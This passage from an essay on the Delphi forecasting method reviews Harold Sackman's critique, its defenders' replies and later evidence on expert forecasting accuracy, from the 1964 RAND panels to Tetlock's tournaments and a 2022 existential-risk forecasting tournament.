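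Dalkey's other results are harder to explain by conformity. Anonymous feedback made the group's answer more accurate more often than not. How much students changed their answers also depended on how far they were from both the group's median and the true answer. If they had only been following the group, their distance from the true answer should not have mattered. It seems that students who knew something about a question changed their answers less than those who were guessing.

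Sackman objected that we can learn little about long-range forecasts from almanac facts. This is a fair objection, because a student may half remember the population of a city, which is impossible with an event that hasn't happened yet. He also cited a real forecast, a Delphi study of the 1952 presidential election, in which the seven panellists wrongly agreed after four rounds that Adlai Stevenson would beat Dwight Eisenhower.

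### Vague questions and quick answers

Sackman compared Delphi's one-sentence questions about complex events to inkblots, onto which people project their own ideas. His main example came from Paul Baran's 1971 study for the Institute on demand for two-way information services in the home. Baran described each of 30 services in about a paragraph. For one called "cashless-society transactions", first-round estimates of the average value of a transaction ranged from $0.01 to $100. Estimates of the share of the market it would reach within five years ranged from 5% to 90%, and estimates of the share of the cost that subscribers would bear ranged from 0% to 100%.

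Two eccentric panellists could produce a range like that, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the panel. But a factor of 10,000 suggests that the panellists were not all pricing the same thing. The example is more worrying because Sackman considered Baran's study one of the best in the Delphi literature.

He also doubted that panellists thought for long. As a panellist in another Bell Canada study, he timed himself and answered 207 items in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each. The instructions said an hour should be enough. He told the study's director he had no confidence in his answers. This is one man's experience, and the questionnaire was unusually long. Joseph Martino, a leading user of Delphi, recommended no more than 25 items. Quick answers are also not always worse. Dalkey and Shure list a short optimum response time among the findings that experiments had established relatively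 well. But those experiments asked for single numbers, and a forecast that depends on law, prices and public taste probably needs more thought.

If the questions were as empty as inkblots, one might expect separate panels to give very different dates. In 1969 McLoughlin put 55 identical questions to two groups of experts. For events expected before 1990, the differences between the two groups' medians had a standard deviation of 3.54 years. Martino called this highly consistent. Sackman disagreed, doubling the figure and concluding that the "true" median could lie up to 7 years on either side of a panel's median, a 14-year band for events expected within 20 years.

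Sackman applied the spread of the *difference* between two medians to each median alone. If the two panels' errors are independent and have the same standard deviation, s, the difference has a standard deviation of s√2. Setting this equal to 3.54 gives s = 2.5 years, so the band is about 5 years on either side, or 10 in all. This is narrower than his band but still wide for a planner who has to choose when to build a factory.

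The calculation also leaves out any error the panels had in common. Experts who read the same journals may all expect a technology too soon. If the panels' errors had a correlation of 0.5, each median would have a standard deviation of 3.54 years, and Sackman's 7 years would be right. In either case, McLoughlin's comparison is evidence of reliability, not validity.

### Who answers for the forecast

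Sackman argued that nobody has to defend the result of a Delphi study. The director says that the forecast belongs to the panel, the panellists are anonymous, and the user can claim to have followed the best advice available. Interested parties can exploit this. His example was a study that the consulting firm Arthur D. Little carried out for the US government on the safe limit for asbestos in workplace air. The firm asked a panel to choose a level from options between 2 and 30 fibres per cubic centimetre. According to a 1973 article in *The New Yorker*, every member of the health panel except Irving Selikoff had worked as a paid consultant to the asbestos industry or received its support for his research. Selikoff asked why anyone should guess at the effects when studies of asbestos workers' deaths had already shown them.

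The panel in this case had a stake in the answer and was asked for opinions where data existed. Both mistakes could also happen with an ordinary committee. Delphi makes the first harder to notice, because readers see a median and can't tell whose answers produced it. An organiser can publish the panellists' names, employers and funding sources without revealing who gave which answer. Gordon and Helmer named their respondents in 1964, and Sackman's own definition of conventional Delphi allows this.

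Anonymity may also matter less than Delphi's developers thought. O'Brien counted 19 studies from 1936 to 1974 that compared anonymous questionnaires with signed ones. Thirteen found no difference in the answers, and most of the other six found differences of little practical importance. But the people in those studies were answering a researcher, and were under less pressure than a panellist who has to contradict a famous colleague.

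Selection continues after a study begins because some panelists drop out. Bedford found that those who dropped out of his study had been considerably more critical of it than those who stayed. If this is common, some of the agreement in the last round comes from people who disagreed having left.

### Delphi against the meeting

Delphi's developers designed it to avoid the faults of meetings, so Sackman looked closely at the experiments that compared the two. In Dalkey's experiments, a group's estimates more often than not became less accurate after face-to-face discussion and more accurate after anonymous feedback. Sackman replied that the difference between the methods was not statistically significant. He also objected that Dalkey had picked the discussion leaders at random, which he said no sensible chairman of a real committee would recommend.

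Campbell's thesis had a stronger result. He randomly assigned graduate students to Delphi panels or face-to-face groups, and the Delphi panels forecast the economic indicators significantly more accurately. Sackman objected that Campbell had handicapped the meetings. They had no leader, the time for each indicator was fixed, and members had to state their estimates openly at set points so that the figures would match the Delphi rounds. The 16 indicators were also partly related, so they were not 16 independent tests. These are good objections, and OBrien, who did not always agree with Sackman, also thought the meetings were too constrained for a conclusive result.

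Sackman wrote that Campbell's Delphi forecasts had not been shown to differ substantively from simple extrapolation. This went further than Campbell's thesis supports, because Campbell never compared the two, as Sackman had noted earlier in the same report.

Sackman was also less strict with evidence that supported him. In 1970 Farquhar asked groups to estimate the labour needed for a complex piece of software, and the face-to-face groups did better than the Delphi group. Sackman called their results "substantially better". According to OBrien, the difference was not statistically significant, and Sackman had discounted Dalkey's comparison for the same reason.

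Dalkey himself came to claim little for anonymous feedback. He and Shure describe its advantage over meetings as slight and report much larger gains from other changes, such as using bigger groups and giving people more facts. Taking the 63rd percentile of panellists' answers instead of the median reduced the error by about 30% on a logarithmic scale, because people tend to underestimate uncertain numbers. This adjustment needed no exchange between panellists. These findings weaken the case for Delphi's procedure, but they support its premise that a group's answers, properly combined, are worth more than one person's.

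### The defenders

The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue in 1975 to responses to Sackman's report. Helmer was the angriest of the defenders. OBrien quotes him as calling the report a "singularly vituperative attack" founded almost entirely on misconception. Yet he accepted that Delphi was open to many justified criticisms and needed more research.

Some of the replies answered Sackman's arguments directly. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies had been run badly, but argued that a technique should not be judged by its poor applications. This is a reasonable answer to the asbestos case and to careless questionnaires, but it doesn't address the complaint that nobody had validated the technique even when people used it well.

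In *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, Helmer (1977) offered evidence on that complaint, though he did not mention Sackman. He cited Robert Ament's check at the Institute of forecasts that Delphi panels had made years earlier. Of the events that the panels had given, say, a 60% chance of occurring by the time of the check, about 60% had occurred. This is the kind of test Sackman had asked for. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of events, which Helmer does not give. With 20 events at 60%, chance alone could easily produce a figure between 40% and 80%. Sackman had also warned that when researchers ask experts whether a vaguely worded event has happened, they are checking one opinion against another.

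Helmer also argued that a planner without a panel's forecasts still has to assume something about the future, and will rely on private expectations that nobody else can examine. A method that improved plans even slightly could therefore be worth its cost. He wanted people to judge forecasts by how well they separated avoidable from unavoidable uncertainty. His argument exposes a gap in Sackman's case, because Sackman recommended that planners give up Delphi without showing that they would do better without it. But the argument justifies Delphi only if the panel's forecasts are better than the planner's own, and Helmer did not compare the two.

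Other defenders argued that Delphi should be judged by a different standard. Joseph Coates argued that its value lay in deliberation and in making participants question their assumptions, and that Sackman had missed the point by asking for reliable data. Linstone and Turoff defined Delphi as a way of structuring communication so that a group can deal with a complex problem. They called it "more of an art than a science" and declined to define it more exactly, because they believed a subject has stopped progressing once someone can define it explicitly. Their book nevertheless ends with a checklist of pitfalls, including illusory expertise, sloppy execution, overselling and deception, that overlap heavily with Sackman's charges.

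Researchers at the Institute had taken a similar position before Sackman's report appeared. In *Forecasting*, Amara and Salancik wrote that forecasting differs from scientific prediction in its purpose rather than its rigour. They argued that a scientist tests a model of the world, while a futures researcher looks for one good enough for people to make decisions with. Roy Amara, who led the Institute, returned to its critics in a 1978 paper that the Institute lists as *Planning, Futures, and the Skeptics*.

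A study meant to help people discuss a problem can succeed even if the dates it forecasts are wrong, and Sackman had already exempted such informal uses from his critique. But many Delphi reports gave medians and quartiles for the dates of particular events. A company deciding when to invest in a new telephone service needed to know how accurate such dates usually were, and defending Delphi as a means of communication could not establish that.

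## How accurate expert panels have proved since

Sackman and his opponents treated three questions about Delphi's accuracy as one. The first is whether a panel's exchange of answers improves on a plain average of its members' opinions. The second is whether the dates it produces are close to correct, since they could be better than the average and still be wrong by decades. The third is whether experts forecast any better than other informed people, however an organiser combines their answers. Researchers have since investigated these questions, mostly in separate studies.

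### Whether the exchange helps

Woudenberg reviewed the quantitative Delphi studies in 1991 and reached a conclusion close to Sackman's. He found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements, and he thought panels agreed mainly because the feedback put pressure on them to conform. In *Delphi* (1991), Rowe, Wright and Bolger suggested why the method might gain so little. Typical Delphi feedback protects panellists from the drawbacks of discussion, but they also lose the benefit of hearing from a member who knows something the others don't.

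A later review, Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), was more favorable to the method. It counted the studies that had compared Delphi with statistical groups, in which the researcher averages independent answers, and with interacting groups, whose members talk face to face.

| Compared with | Delphi more accurate | Tie | Delphi less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical groups | 12 | 2 | 2 |
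| Interacting groups | 5 | 2 | 1 |

If Delphi and plain averaging were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. For the 5 to 1 split between Delphi and meetings, the figure is 22%. The evidence that Delphi beats meetings is therefore weaker than the evidence that it beats plain averaging. The counts also don't show how large the differences were. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured procedures.

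Most of these experiments asked students almanac questions or short-range forecasts, because the researchers needed answers they could check. The feedback was often just a median or an average. Rowe and Wright thought this made it hard to generalise, and that a Delphi study run to ideal specifications might do better. That is plausible, since an engineer can give a colleague a reason to change their mind, which a student guessing at a population figure usually can't do. But the experiments may also overstate how well Delphi works, because students guessing at facts don't share a profession's hopes for its own technology. When everyone on a panel is too optimistic, feedback from the other members can't correct them. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with the review, notes that validation studies were few and often left out the relevant conditions.

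In 2011, Graefe and Armstrong ran one of the better comparisons, dividing 227 people among face-to-face meetings, Delphi, prediction markets and nominal groups, whose members write down estimates before discussing them. Each group estimated ten factual percentages. The four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy overall. Delphi was as accurate as the meetings on eight questions and more accurate on two. It was also more accurate than a plain average of independent estimates.

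Schoenegger and colleagues reported a similar test in 2024 with language models in place of panellists. GPT-4 and Claude 2, both since superseded, forecast the answers to 31 yes-or-no questions from a public tournament, then saw the median human forecast and revised their own. The revision improved their accuracy by 17% to 28%. Averaging the human forecasts with the models' unrevised ones was more accurate still.

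### What became of the 1964 forecasts

None of this shows whether a panel can date an event decades ahead. Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study is now old enough to check, but its wording makes a fair test difficult. The table below lists items from the science and automation panels whose final median date was printed as a number and was no later than 2000. It leaves out four that no outcome could clearly confirm or refute: ultra-light materials, "reliable" weather forecasts, "widely accepted" personality drugs and widespread automatic decision-making by managers.

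| Event | Median | Interquartile range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective fertility control by a pill or other simple, inexpensive means | 1970 | 1970–1983 | US regulators had approved the pill in 1960 |
| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft | 1974 | 1970–1977 | Many small aircraft still fly untracked |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No commercial power station |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | 2023, on verbal questions |
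| Limited control of regional weather at acceptable cost | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Has not happened |
| General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Has not happened |
| Control of some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | Successful gene therapy reported in 2000 |

The forecast for hereditary defects was very good. In 2000 French doctors reported that they had restored the immune systems of infants with an inherited deficiency by modifying their own bone-marrow cells outside the body. The majority was right not to give way to the dissenters who thought treatment would have to reach the embryo. The contraceptive forecast deserves much less credit, because the pill was already on sale.

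About half of the seven events should have happened by their median dates. Only two did, but that could easily be bad luck. The panellists' 90%-sure dates were typically 1.8 times as far away as their even-chance dates, which would put the 90% dates at about 2004 for fusion, 2011 for weather control and 2018 for general immunisation. Five of the seven events had still not happened by dates estimated this way. Well-judged confidence would have left fewer than one. This second result is harder to excuse, because it shows that the panellists badly underestimated how late the events might be.

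Seven items are a small sample, and five of them come from a list that Gordon and Helmer had picked for its possible military uses. The four items left out above also matter, because Gordon counted three of them as successes when he looked back at the study in a later handbook chapter. He listed 13 forecasts as on target and 5 as big misses, but he called the review cursory, and it gives no dates, so an invention that came thirty years late counts the same as one that came on time. He also credits the panel with forecasting "more reliable" weather forecasts, when it had forecast "reliable" ones. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short retrospective for RAND, likewise picks out hits such as artificial organs and automatic translation without comparing their arrival dates with the forecast years.

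The population forecasts are easier to check because they are numbers. The panel's median for 2000 was 5.1 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the panel's forecast was well below a simple extrapolation of past growth. The panellists were right that growth would slow, but they expected it to slow far too soon. Growth at 2% a year from 1963, close to the rate at the time, would have produced a population of about 6.4 billion in 2000, an error of 0.3 billion, compared with the panel's 1 billion. The forecast for 2100 was worse. As Bauman points out, the panel expected 8 billion people by then, but the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020.

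The space forecasts failed for a different reason. The panel expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and people to have landed on Mars by 2000. The panelists agreed remarkably closely about events in the following 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable that the specialists expected to keep. In effect, the panel was predicting that Congress would keep funding its profession's plans, which Congress did not do after the Apollo landings.

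### Other long-range forecasts

Large checks of this kind are rare. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a study by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains that a properly designed experiment on ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years to give a result. Researchers therefore use old forecasts, which nobody wrote with scoring in mind.

The best-known set of forecasts comes from a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, not from a Delphi study. They listed 100 technical innovations likely by 2000 and suggested that they would agree with about 90–95% of them. According to Open Philanthropy, about 45% came true. Its reviewers warned that many items were ambiguous, that it was unclear how far the book was meant as a forecast at all, and that without a baseline nobody can tell how obvious the successful items looked at the time.

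Forecasters of military technology seem to have done better. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* gives an average accuracy of 0.76 for forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020, with significantly better results for information technology than for physical technology. The 1964 panels' failures on fusion and weather control fit that pattern, though the IQ machine they forecast, an information technology, was some thirty years late. Experts judged how far each military forecast had come true, so Sackman's worry about checking one opinion against another applies here too. In a report for Open Philanthropy, the consulting firm Bryce Space and Technology recalled that in its earlier analyses for the US Defense Department, technology forecasts of more than ten years were less accurate than shorter ones. In those analyses, forecasts based on quantitative information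 were also more accurate than those made by other methods.

Japan's Science and Technology Agency ran large Delphi surveys in 1970 and 1977, whereas few of the American studies were repeated by the same body. Yoichi Kaya (1978), in *エネルギーと技術予測* ("Energy and Technology Forecasting"), compared the dates the two Japanese surveys gave for nuclear technology.

| Technology | Date in 1970 survey | Date in 1977 survey | Years ahead in 1970 | Years ahead in 1977 |
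|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge plant for enriching uranium | 1983 | 1989 | 13 | 12 |
| Fast breeder reactors | 1988 | 1999 | 18 | 22 |

After seven years of work, the expected wait for the enrichment plant had shortened by one year, while the wait for the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, had lengthened by four. Kaya explained that the world economy had worsened after 1970, making people less inclined to assume rapid growth, and that engineers had found the problems harder than they first expected. He added that similar delays had appeared in many other fields.

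The revised date for enrichment was fairly accurate, since Japan's commercial centrifuge plant at Rokkasho opened in 1992. The breeder forecast failed again. Monju, Japan's prototype, started up in 1994, leaked sodium coolant the next year and hardly ran afterwards, and in 2016 the government decided to close it. A planner who had seen the breeder date move later between 1970 and 1977 would have had good reason to distrust the new one. A single survey can't show that a forecast date is receding, however narrow its interquartile range.

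### Whether experts beat other people

Kaya also reported a small result that bears on who should sit on a panel. He asked two pairs of university researchers, all at or near specialist level in energy, for the probabilities of seven developments over the next ten years. The pair with a hydrogen specialist gave a 60% chance that someone would demonstrate the practicality of hydrogen energy, while the other pair gave 20%. The pair with a nuclear specialist gave an 80% chance that light-water reactors, the ordinary kind of nuclear plant, would prove safe and economic and win wider acceptance, while the hydrogen pair gave 25%. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 suggest that the lower figure was the better forecast. Four people are too few to prove much, but the example counts against always using the specialist's estimate.

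The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested expertise on a much larger scale. From the 1980s to 2003 he collected about 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. For a typical question, they estimated how likely something was to stay the same, increase or decrease. Tetlock scored the estimates on calibration (events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time) and discrimination (events that happen should be given higher probabilities than those that don't).

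*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that the experts did barely better than someone who gave all three outcomes an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that extrapolated the recent past. Specialists were about as accurate in their own field as well-informed people from other fields, though both did better than undergraduates working from short fact sheets. This only partly supports Sackman, because some knowledge clearly helped, even though specialist knowledge added little to being well informed.

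Tetlock then worked with Barbara Mellers on a forecasting tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. Their Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers, most of them not specialists in the subjects, to forecast about 500 world events. The project scored each forecast with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the probability and what happened, so confident mistakes get larger penalties. In the score's simplest form, a forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

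The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training. About an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and in the first year teams were 23% more accurate than individuals. The organisers named the top 2% or so "superforecasters", and about 70% of them kept that standing from one year to the next. Because skill lasted, an organiser could choose panellists by their record, which Delphi's users had almost never been able to do.

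The tournament also provides evidence on the value of exchange between forecasters. In 2017, Atanasov and colleagues compared team forecasts with prediction markets, using 261 events and more than 2,400 people. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the team forecasts. The team forecasts beat the market after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then made the combined probability more extreme. Much of the improvement came from arithmetic applied after the discussion, as Dalkey and Shure had found with almanac questions.

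Sackman had complained of vague questions that nobody could check. Tournament organisers fixed this by giving each question a definite outcome, a deadline and usually a source that would settle it, but this meant forecasting over shorter periods. Most of the questions closed within a year, whereas the 1964 panels looked up to fifty years ahead. A good record on next spring's elections may be little evidence of skill at forecasting fusion power.

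In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues scored judgements he had collected from experts in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting which borders would change. Specialist knowledge can evidently improve forecasts over decades in some subjects, but there may be no way to tell which ones without scoring past forecasts.

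### A tournament about the end of the century

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, addressed the problem of forecasting distant events with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about threats such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they saw another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. The method resembled Delphi in using several rounds and sharing participants' reasons, but participants argued directly with one another, and the organisers paid them for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

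The experts and superforecasters hardly persuaded each other in months of argument. At the end, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among the AI specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters. On this subject, at least, the panellists did not conform as easily as Sackman had feared.

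Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the tournament also included questions with earlier deadlines. In 2025 the Institute checked those whose deadlines had passed. Both groups had given low probabilities to what then happened in AI.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
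| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts came closer on all four than the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, so specialist knowledge was of some use here. Both groups made the opposite error on some climate technologies, expecting faster progress than there was. Across all the questions that had come due, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Institute also found no link between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the risk of extinction, so three years of results gave no reason to prefer either the experts' estimate of 6% or the superforecasters' 1%.
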